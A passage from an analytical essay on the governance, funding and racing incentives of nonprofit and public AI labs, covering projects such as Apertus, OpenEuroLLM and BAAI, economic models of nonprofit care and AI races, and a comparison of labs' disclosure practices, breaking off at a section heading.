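*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) sets out how the project makes decisions, who funds it and how it handles consent from the programmers whose code it uses. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues hoped other open projects would learn from it. Few companies publish anything comparable about their models. Four of the nine authors worked for ServiceNow, four for Hugging Face and one for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

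ServiceNow trained the smallest of BigCode's second-generation models in 2024, Hugging Face the middle one and Nvidia the largest. Outside researchers could join the discussions and inspect the data, but would have found it hard to overrule the companies that owned the chips.

Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive in Paris, supplied the training code for BigCode's 2024 models and used its influence to make the project more open. It asked anyone who trained a model on its collection to release the model openly, identify the code used and let the code's authors opt out. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the archive gives each piece of software a permanent identifier, which lets outsiders check exactly what went into the training data. Depending on a supplier for something scarce can therefore make a project more open if the supplier wants openness.

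Linåker and colleagues looked for wider patterns by interviewing 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, including ones run by volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. The projects ranged from centralised efforts under one company to decentralised grassroots groups, and most had fairly formal rules and professional staff.

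They also found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and that many more people join after the release, when they can adapt and test the model. By then the small group has already chosen the training data and architecture and spent most of the money, so public participation tends to come too late to affect the decisions that matter most for the model's capabilities. BigScience and EleutherAI were unusual in opening up the early stages, as is Marin, a newer project that makes its development public from the first day.

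The study describes how developers see their own projects, and its 17 interviews can't show which form of governance works best. Two of its four authors were also close to the subject. One worked at Hugging Face, and another had helped write BigCode's governance card.

### Switzerland trains its own model

The Swiss AI Initiative depends less on any one company than BigScience did. Its main members are the federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, whose Alps machine has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The board that oversees the universities gave the wider programme CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, on top of the computer time. University staff rather than a company's engineers led the model training.

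The initiative released its Apertus models on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). The two sizes have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both were trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The initiative describes the models as fully open (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus*). Unlike BigScience, it has been able to continue its work. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added step-by-step reasoning and the ability to handle inputs other than text.

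The table uses the rule of thumb to compare the largest models from these projects with OpenAI's. The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Microsoft |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10²³ | French state |
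| GPT-4 | 2023 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 2 × 10²⁵ | Microsoft |
| StarCoder 2 | 2024 | 15 billion | 4.3 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | Nvidia |
| Apertus | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Swiss universities' computing centre |

BLOOM came two years after GPT-3 and used slightly more compute. Apertus came more than two years after GPT-4 but used about a third as much. So public consortia were still fairly close to the leading commercial labs in 2022, but they have since fallen further behind even though their budgets have grown.

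Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that after a year Apertus had passed four million downloads and found practical uses, but weaknesses on important tasks still limited its ability to compete. Openness doesn't explain why it lagged, since in September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight models, which companies had built, only about four months behind the best closed ones.

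Companies also have many users, whose questions and complaints show developers where a model fails. In September 2026 the Apertus team announced a partnership with Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, to get feedback from users of Proton's AI assistant, Lumo, who choose whether to share it (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, is the initiative's strategic partner. Neither company controls the model, and anyone who disliked their influence could take the published code and data elsewhere, although they would still need a machine like Alps.

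### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM has more partners than Apertus and isn't based at a single institution. It started in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a three-year budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. That averages about €620,000 a year per partner. The budget doesn't include most of the compute, which comes from EuroHPC machines in several countries.

The partners plan fully open models in 35 languages. According to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads the project with Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish lab Silo AI, which the American chip maker AMD bought in 2024 for $665 million. So a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology began with a co-leader from an American company's subsidiary. AMD's interests fit the project's quite well, as Nvidia's fit Ai2's.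 The larger problem is that the money has to cover research at 20 institutions as well as training a model. A single lab with the same budget could spend much more of it on one team.

### The Beijing Academy of AI and its offshoots

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) shows how successful a public institute can be at producing companies. It opened in November 2018 with support from the city government and China's science ministry. Its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi.

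On 1 June 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each token, so it needed much less compute than this comparison suggests. It was still a remarkable project for a nonprofit institute. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, led the team of about a hundred researchers.

Zhipu, one of the companies often described as a BAAI offshoot, came out of Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua in 2019, before Wu Dao. But it is closely linked to BAAI. Tang and his colleagues developed GLM, one of the language models in the Wu Dao family, and published it in 2021 under the names of both Tsinghua and BAAI. Zhipu built its commercial models on GLM and still uses the name. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

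Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's and a co-author of the GLM paper, also worked on Wu Dao and co-founded Moonshot in 2023. Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua researcher who led part of Wu Dao, helped start ModelBest in 2022. BAAI gave these people money, compute and a large shared project at the right time, but saying it founded their companies would overstate its role. Tsinghua had employed or taught all three, and it deserves at least as much credit.

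Moonshot has since come very close to the frontier. Its K3 model scored 88.3 on a test of how well AI agents carry out command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, according to Mozilla. Closed models still did clearly better at professional office work. BAAI itself has moved towards robotics, models that handle images and video, and free tools for developers.

BAAI lost researchers without being converted into a company, and Ai2 lost its Olmo team in much the same way. Ai2's donors were paying for open science, but Beijing's government wanted a local AI industry, so it could regard the departures from BAAI as a return on its investment.

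### A "CERN for AI"

CERN has been the favourite model for people who want governments to build AI together. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and its scientists publish what they find. Those who cite CERN as a model disagree about whether a joint AI laboratory should publish its findings too.

In March 2023, LAION, a German nonprofit known for its open datasets, launched a petition asking governments to pay for a shared facility with at least 100,000 AI chips, where researchers could train large open models and study their safety. LAION argued mainly that universities and small companies could not examine the most capable models, let alone build them.

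In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the name and part of the idea when she announced plans for very large computing centres, or gigafactories, as a partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". It would be for all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", she said, as quoted in European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The plan offers access to computers but doesn't oblige anyone to publish the models they train on them.

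Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed almost the opposite in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be highly secure and focus on safety. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, because its member states would ban all others. Members would share the benefits but not the models. Miotti had worked at Conjecture, which likewise kept its research private for safety reasons.

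The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, takes a position between these two. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes giving excellent researchers plenty of resources and autonomy to build AI that people can trust. In an earlier report, CFG argued that making frontier AI safe was an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU could not leave it to "foreign, profit-driven companies" or rely on regulation alone. In the same report, CFG promised Europe its own frontier models, a flourishing start-up industry and better defences against cyberwarfare. A laboratory with all these aims would soon have to choose between them, for example when a safety test delayed a model that start-ups were waiting for.

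### Objections

A common worry is that many governments will decide too slowly. Von der Leyen proposed pooling AI research on the model of CERN in July 2024, and the European laboratory closest to her idea should open in the second quarter of 2027, almost three years later. Over a similar period, BLOOM's generation of models became obsolete. But BigScience, which had one machine, one training team and one main grant, took only about 18 months from the first conversations to a finished model. Slowness therefore seems to come less from public money than from spreading money and authority across many partners. A single laboratory with its own director could avoid much of this delay, although its budget would still need political approval.

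Critics also fear that a public laboratory would add another competitor to the race. CFG replies that a public-private nonprofit could shield researchers from the pressure to "release or perish" and let them try riskier ideas. But CFG also supports handing off successful projects once "private capital can take over". The researchers might be free from commercial pressure for a few years and then produce several new companies that face it.

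The choice of research also matters. The early priorities for a European nonprofit lab included AI agents and reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). The leading companies are competing hard in both areas. LawZero has a much better claim to be staying out of the race, because it is trying to build a system without goals. Hausenloy and his co-authors propose avoiding this problem by banning all other projects, which would require the United States and China to agree to the ban and submit to checks.

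Security may be the hardest problem for an AI project modeled on CERN. CERN has few secrets to protect, and scientists from all over the world work there. The weights of a dangerous model fit on a few disks, and every additional member state brings more staff whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. One answer is to let most researchers send questions to a model on a guarded server while a small, vetted team handles the weights. This protects the model reasonably well, but it gives outsiders roughly the access that EleutherAI's founders found inadequate when OpenAI offered it. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international project could concentrate on safety research and get access to companies' models. Such a project would have fewer secrets of its own but would need the companies' cooperation.

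Even a well-run laboratory would have to buy chips from American companies. Tarkowski and Sieker, in *Public AI Policy Brief*, warn that if Europe joins the race without its own idea of what AI is for, it may spend billions and become more dependent. The risk of dependence is greater with rented cloud services than with machines that a public body owns. Nvidia can't easily take back the chips in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, even if it refuses to sell the country its next ones.

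In October 2026, CERN itself agreed to a partnership with the company Mistral to develop AI models, according to *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch particle physics institute.

### What governments have paid for

By December 2026 European governments had offered far more money for computing centres than for public laboratories. In July the EU invited companies to bid for €10 billion in public funding to build seven gigafactories, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. LAION had asked for 100,000 chips, but companies will build these centres. Only about €1 billion of the money was firmly committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*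 (Stan, 2026).

The private share of funding for Europe's AI plans has been unclear before. InvestAI, the wider programme behind the gigafactories, had a headline figure of €200 billion. A group of about 70 companies, led by an American venture capital firm, had pledged €150 billion of that. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked who would provide the money, neither EU officials nor the group would give an interview.

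Research has received much smaller sums. RAISE gets €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. It is a "virtual institute" that links existing European research groups working on AI for science and has no central laboratory, so it resembles OpenEuroLLM more than CERN.

The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The laboratory will be a nonprofit, and private partners have promised an initial €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*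 (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts total initial funding at more than €1 billion.

The private money comes to €160 million a year, nearly five times what donors gave OpenAI in its early years and roughly what Meta planned to spend on AI every day in 2025. EFAI's private partners can't take a dividend, but they will provide most of its announced funding. If they ask the laboratory for work that's useful to them, its director will find it harder to refuse than the head of a Swiss university would.

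## Should a nonprofit be expected to race more carefully?

A nonprofit lab has no owners seeking a profit, but its staff, funders and directors may have other reasons to hurry. Whether it is more careful than a company probably depends on how often labs cut corners for their owners' profit rather than for those other reasons.

Economists have been studying how nonprofits behave since the 1960s, focusing mostly on hospitals. In *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, Malani, Philipson and David found a large body of research but no accepted theory.

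### Paying for what you can't inspect

In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), Hansmann explains why people trust nonprofits by starting from a problem he called contract failure. Someone who pays a relief organisation to feed people abroad can't see whether the food arrives, but if the organisation is a nonprofit, it has no owner who would profit from withholding the food.

Hansmann's theory of contract failure is about people who pay for something they can't easily inspect. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but only confuses matters for those that serve customers. The theory fits AI labs in one respect, since outsiders can't easily inspect how carefully a lab tests its models. But a serious AI accident would mostly harm people who are neither donors nor customers. A lab could keep every promise to its users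 and donors and still take large risks with everyone else.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. The article says it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and company managers would gain from cheating. The risk of getting caught also matters, and it is small at a charity that nobody monitors closely.

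### What a manager does with the savings

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a small model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. In it, a seller collects the price and then chooses the quality, when the customer can no longer do anything about it.

Suppose a lab has already sold a year's access to an AI model and could save $1 million by skipping a safety test that no customer will ask about. Skipping it would trouble the director as much as losing $600,000. If she owns the lab, she skips the test because she keeps the $1 million. If the lab is a nonprofit, she can only spend the savings on perks such as a nicer office. The perks are worth perhaps $500,000 to her, so she runs the test.

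A director who would mind only as much as losing $300,000 skips the test whether the lab is nonprofit or commercial, and one who would mind more than losing $1 million always runs it. The legal form affects the decision only for directors in between.

Glaeser and Shleifer write c(q) for the cost of providing quality q, and b for the seller's loss in reputation or conscience from each unit of missing quality. The owner of a company raises quality until another unit costs b, so that c′(q) = b. The head of a nonprofit values a dollar of perks at only d, which is less than 1, so she raises quality until d × c′(q) = b. Because each further unit of quality costs more than the last, she chooses a higher quality than the owner does.

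Nonprofit status encourages care only if the founder can't later convert the nonprofit into a company and keep the savings from being less careful. Glaeser and Shleifer thought that US law made such conversions unattractive enough, though they knew of abuses. They also expected very profitable firms to avoid nonprofit status, because extra perks are worth little to someone who already has plenty. A lab that came close to general AI would expect enormous profits, so its leaders would have the strongest reason to change its legal form when its care mattered most.

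The model fits AI labs badly in another respect. Glaeser and Shleifer predict that a nonprofit will provide better quality as its donors give more, because a second expensive office is worth less to the director than the first. But an AI lab can spend a surplus on chips, and hardly any lab has enough of them. If the director values a dollar of compute as much as a dollar of income, d equals 1, and the nonprofit skimps on quality as much as a company would.

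In *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions* (1969), which became a well-known journal article in 1970, Newhouse suggested what people at a nonprofit might pursue instead of profit. Nobody can judge a nonprofit hospital's administrator by profit, so pay and promotion have to depend on something else, which Newhouse thought was largely the hospital's prestige. In his model, the people in charge want to treat as many patients as well as the budget allows. They therefore neglect cheaper services that some patients would prefer, and buy impressive equipment that other hospitals already have.

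An AI lab run this way would train the largest model it could afford, even if a similar one already existed. EleutherAI and Ai2 now build small models for researchers, but this is consistent with Newhouse because both did so after the largest models had become too expensive for them. Prestige could also make a lab more careful if researchers admired thorough testing as much as high benchmark scores.

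Companies have their own reasons to be careful. Felstead notes that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if customers or regulators demand it. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status when a firm can sustain a reputation. People use a chatbot every day and can leave if it gets worse, so its maker has a good reason to keep it reliable. Reputation protects much less against rare disasters, since a lab may look trustworthy until one happens. So if nonprofit status makes labs safer at all, it should help more with preventing disasters than with everyday quality.

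### A model of the race

The seller in Glaeser and Shleifer's model has already been paid and has no rival to beat, whereas a lab in an AI race both saves money and gets ahead by skipping a test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of such a race.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7, which scores 0.2.

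A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe AI as much as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would win one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

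s = μ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
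| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. They were surprised to find that the danger is never greater when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they do. They suggested that groups should build trust or merge.

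When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. Playing a game is very different from running a lab, but the result is worrying for charities because they usually have less money and compute than their commercial rivals, and a charity that is behind and still determined to win may be the most dangerous competitor in the race.

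Among other simplifications, teams in the model choose their level of safety once, can't respond as the race unfolds, and all have the same enmity towards one another. The model's percentages are useful for comparing situations, but not for estimating the danger from real labs.

### When would a lab give way?

Take a team that can win the race with a 0.6 chance that its AI will be safe. Winning is worth 0.6 to it. If it holds back, a rival will win with a 0.7 chance of safety, which is worth 0.7 × (1 − e). The team gives way only if

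0.7 × (1 − e) > 0.6,

so e has to be below about 0.14. A team that values a rival's safe success at 80% of its own therefore races, even though it knows that the rival is safer.

Now suppose the team believes the rival's chance of safety is only 0.5. Giving way is then worth at most 0.5, so the team races even at e = 0, when it doesn't care who wins.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that overtaking is not worthwhile for the follower. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety then equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, its safety is 0.7 if e is about 0.14, but only 0.2 if e is 0.5. A charity in second place could therefore make the race safer without winning it, provided the leader believed that the charity would not try to overtake.

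In this example, a lab's legal form matters only if it changes what the lab believes about its rivals, how much it gains from winning, or the value of e.

A charity that exists to benefit humanity can count a rival's safe success as its own, which should lower e. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful leader and help it instead was nearly a promise to act as if e were zero. A company's shareholders lose their expected profits when a rival wins. But people at a charity can also care strongly about who wins, especially if they founded it to keep power away from a particular company.

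Nonprofit status does not in itself make people trust a competitor more, and it may even have the opposite effect, because a lab that presents itself as the alternative to Google will tend to attract people who distrust Google. If they put the chance that Google's AI would be safe at 0.5 when it is really 0.7, they will race with the best intentions and make the outcome worse.

The ban on paying out profit most directly affects the gain from winning. Suppose safe success brings the winning team a private reward g on top of the value that everyone shares. Winning is then worth 0.6 × (1 + g), and a team with e = 0 gives way to the safer rival only if g is below about 0.17, so even a modest private reward makes it race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding a promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profit.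 OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose. A charity pays no such reward to owners, but its staff can still gain fame, influence and better jobs.

The commercial prize may matter a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much compute to use to make their AI more capable. Working faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab ruins all three. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the added danger.

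| Case in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One of the three slows almost to a stop | 57% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| Three labs, but arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| Three labs under a common limit that best serves their joint interests | 6% |

Gan took the 75% figure from a forecasting group's scenario, so the differences between the cases are more informative than the levels. But the differences also depend on that figure. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common limit if the risk from racing is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%.

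The table partly supports the hope behind nonprofit AI, since labs that didn't compete for a prize would go much more slowly. But the prize has to disappear for all of them. If one lab holds back alone, its rivals only reduce the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety that a common limit would bring.

### "Better us than them"

A lab that worries about safety usually defends racing by saying that others will build general AI anyway, so a careful lab should build it first. Altman made a version of this argument about Google in 2015. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the prize was so great that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow it down, according to Quartz. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticised him for affirming his commitment to racing and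 ruling out most alternatives on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

The argument holds if its assumptions are true. A 0.6 chance that the winner's AI is safe is better than a 0.5 chance, so a lab should try to win if it really is more careful than its rivals and they won't stop.

But every team can use the same argument. Imagine two labs that would each reach a 0.9 chance of safety if they took another year. Each believes the other will rush and reach only 0.5, so each rushes too and reaches 0.6. Each lab then points to the other's haste as proof that it had to hurry. This can happen even if both labs are sincere and neither wants money.

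Entering the race can also make the other labs speed up. Suppose a careless lab is certain to win if it races alone, and its AI has a 0.5 chance of being safe. A careful newcomer, whose AI has a 0.6 chance of being safe, then enters with an even chance of winning. If the old lab changes nothing, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.55. If the old lab responds by cutting its own chance of safety to 0.3, the overall chance falls to 0.45, and the more careful newcomer has made the world less safe. This happens whenever the old lab's chance of safety drops below 0.4.

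In Gan's model, a third lab that races like the others raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If it joins and then slows almost to a stop, the risk is 57%, still slightly higher than if it had never joined. This comparison is rough, because Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. The model also leaves out any useful safety research a real newcomer might do and any better laws it might help to pass.

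Profit-seeking firms can also restrain themselves, so others will not necessarily go ahead regardless, but this works only if the firms recognise the danger and can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and would both lose all of it in a disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they do not keep racing, because each does better by pausing until safety research catches up. In between, they may do either, so a lab that expects its rival to race can help to bring the race about.

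In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories worked for very different kinds of lab. They included Amodei, whose company is a public benefit corporation, and senior scientists from OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, and from Meta and Google DeepMind, which are ordinary businesses. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

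In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. We would expect such appeals if the main obstacle to slowing down is what labs believe about their rivals. They are weak evidence of how labs will act, since a lab gives up much less by asking for a common limit than by slowing down alone.

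### Disclosure can speed up a race or slow it down

If nonprofits publish more than companies, they also change what their rivals know. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, which seems to count against publishing, but later work has qualified this finding. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites a model in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is very hostile and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

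Publishing research findings differs from publishing capability levels because rivals can use the findings. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common limit if all of them publish every finding at once, since none can get ahead. A single open lab among secretive ones doesn't have this effect, because it shares its findings without receiving any from its rivals. This is close to Bostrom's warning that openness could erase a careful leader's lead.

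*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. In the model, labs with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Ding points out that OpenAI started an effort on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about progress rather than safety, but the example shows how quickly a lab can react.

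A charity with no profits to lose should mind such pursuit less and so publish more warnings. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance if preventing the accident is the lab's only reason to give them. The proof does not hold if the lab also gets an outside reward for reporting, which could include grants or prestige. A charity that publishes warnings partly to impress its donors might therefore publish some that do more harm than good.

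### What to look for

Companies keep their methods secret mainly to make money for their owners. A charity has no owners, and publishing helps it recruit researchers and show donors what they paid for, so one should expect it to disclose more than a company. The difference should be greatest for training data, code and failed experiments, because companies that sell chips or cloud services may also give away model weights to attract business. A charity may still keep dangerous findings private, and one that sells its models has some of a company's reasons for secrecy.

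The case for lower risk depends on more conditions. The people in charge must value the savings from skimping on safety less than an owner would, since an owner could keep them. The lab must also either be out of the race, or be willing to let a careful rival win and believe that such a rival exists.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit labs disclose more than companies with similarly capable models | Companies disclose as much about data, code and failures |
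| A lab discloses less once it has investors or sells its models | Its disclosure stays the same after the change |
| Away from a close race, nonprofits skip fewer of the tests that nobody would miss | Both kinds of lab skip them equally often |
| In a close race between labs that distrust each other, nonprofits take about as much risk as companies | Nonprofits regularly delay releases while their rivals go ahead |
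| A lab that is behind but still trying to win takes more risk, whatever its legal form | Labs that lag behind test as thoroughly as the leaders |
| A lab that doesn't try to win takes less risk in building AI, whatever its legal form | Labs outside the race build equally dangerous systems with as little care |

Disclosure is much easier to check than risk. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that any quality too vague to write into a contract is probably also hard for researchers to measure. Outsiders certainly can't easily see how carefully a lab developed an unreleased AI model. Glaeser and Shleifer also expect founders who care more about quality to choose nonprofit status. If nonprofit labs turn out to be more careful, the reason may be their founders, who might have run a company just as carefully.

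## Do nonprofit labs disclose more than companies?

In theory, a charity should publish more than a company with similarly capable models, and anyone can look up whether it does.

A lab can show outsiders how it made a model by releasing the weights, the training data, the training code, and figures for the compute it used. It can also publish the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, reports of incidents such as misuse, and its financial accounts. Some labs publish their training data but hardly mention safety tests, and others do the reverse.

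The table compares nine labs in late 2025 and 2026. Its entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek mostly follow *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which examined each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

| Lab and model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Compute | Risk tests | Incidents | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
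| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No regular reports | Tax return |
| EleutherAI, Pythia | Yes | Yes, though part was later withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Few | No regular reports | Tax return |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | Yes | Yes, as scripts that rebuild it | Yes | Yes | Some | No regular reports | Public budgets |
| OpenAI, main models | No | No | No | No | Yes | Misuse reports | Tax return for the charity only |
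| Anthropic, Claude | No | Very little | No | No | Yes | Misuse reports | Listed-company accounts, but only since its November 2026 listing |
| Google, Gemini | No | Very little | No | Very little | Yes, sometimes late | Misuse reports | Listed-company accounts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Size and broad sources | No | Partly | Few | Few | Listed-company accounts |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Size only | No | Partly | Few | None | None |
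| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 | Yes | Most of it | Yes | Partly | Some | Few | Listed-company accounts |

The nonprofit projects clearly disclose the most about how they made their models, with Nvidia close behind, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the most about risk tests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such an announcement is a warning, but it also advertises the model's abilities. None of the nonprofit projects has published anything comparable, because none has a model that capable.

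Open weights also make it harder to report incidents. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on misuse that the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Ai2 could hardly write such a report, because people who download Olmo run it on their own machines, where Ai2 can't see what they do.

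The leading companies still kept their compute figures private in December 2026. That month, Ritchie (2026) asked them in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* to state how much compute they had used to train each model. Altman had recently promised to be "extremely transparent", and Ritchie pointed out that the companies already know these figures and could publish them right away.

### What a fully open release contains

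EleutherAI set the pattern with Pythia in 2023. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and published 154 snapshots of each. Because the text and its order are public, a researcher can work out exactly what a model had been trained on by any snapshot.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes what it calls the "model flow", meaning every dataset, training stage and snapshot along the way. It also gives enough detail for outsiders to estimate costs. Ai2 reports that the extra reinforcement learning for one version, Olmo 3.1 Think, took 21 days on 224 chips. That makes

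21 × 24 × 224 ≈ 113,000 chip-hours,

or about $226,000 at $2 an hour.

The Swiss AI Initiative published training code and snapshots for Apertus, along with the scripts that rebuild its training data. It says it left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even where it had older copies. It also skipped some tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, to make the model less likely to memorize passages. Outsiders can check both claims because they can get the data.

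An open licence lets other researchers build on the data as well as inspect it. In November 2026 a team in Tokyo released a quite different kind of language model that it had trained on Olmo 3's text, along with 386 snapshots of its own. *SwaFlow* (2026) explains that the licence lets anyone redistribute the text with attribution, so the team can share exactly the text its models were trained on at each step.

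Publishing training data carries legal risks. Pythia's training text included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library. The site hosting the books removed them in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. EleutherAI and its partners later built a new collection from public-domain and openly licensed text. Companies face the same problem with more money at stake. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives legal risk as a reason developers allow so little access to their data.

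### How the index works

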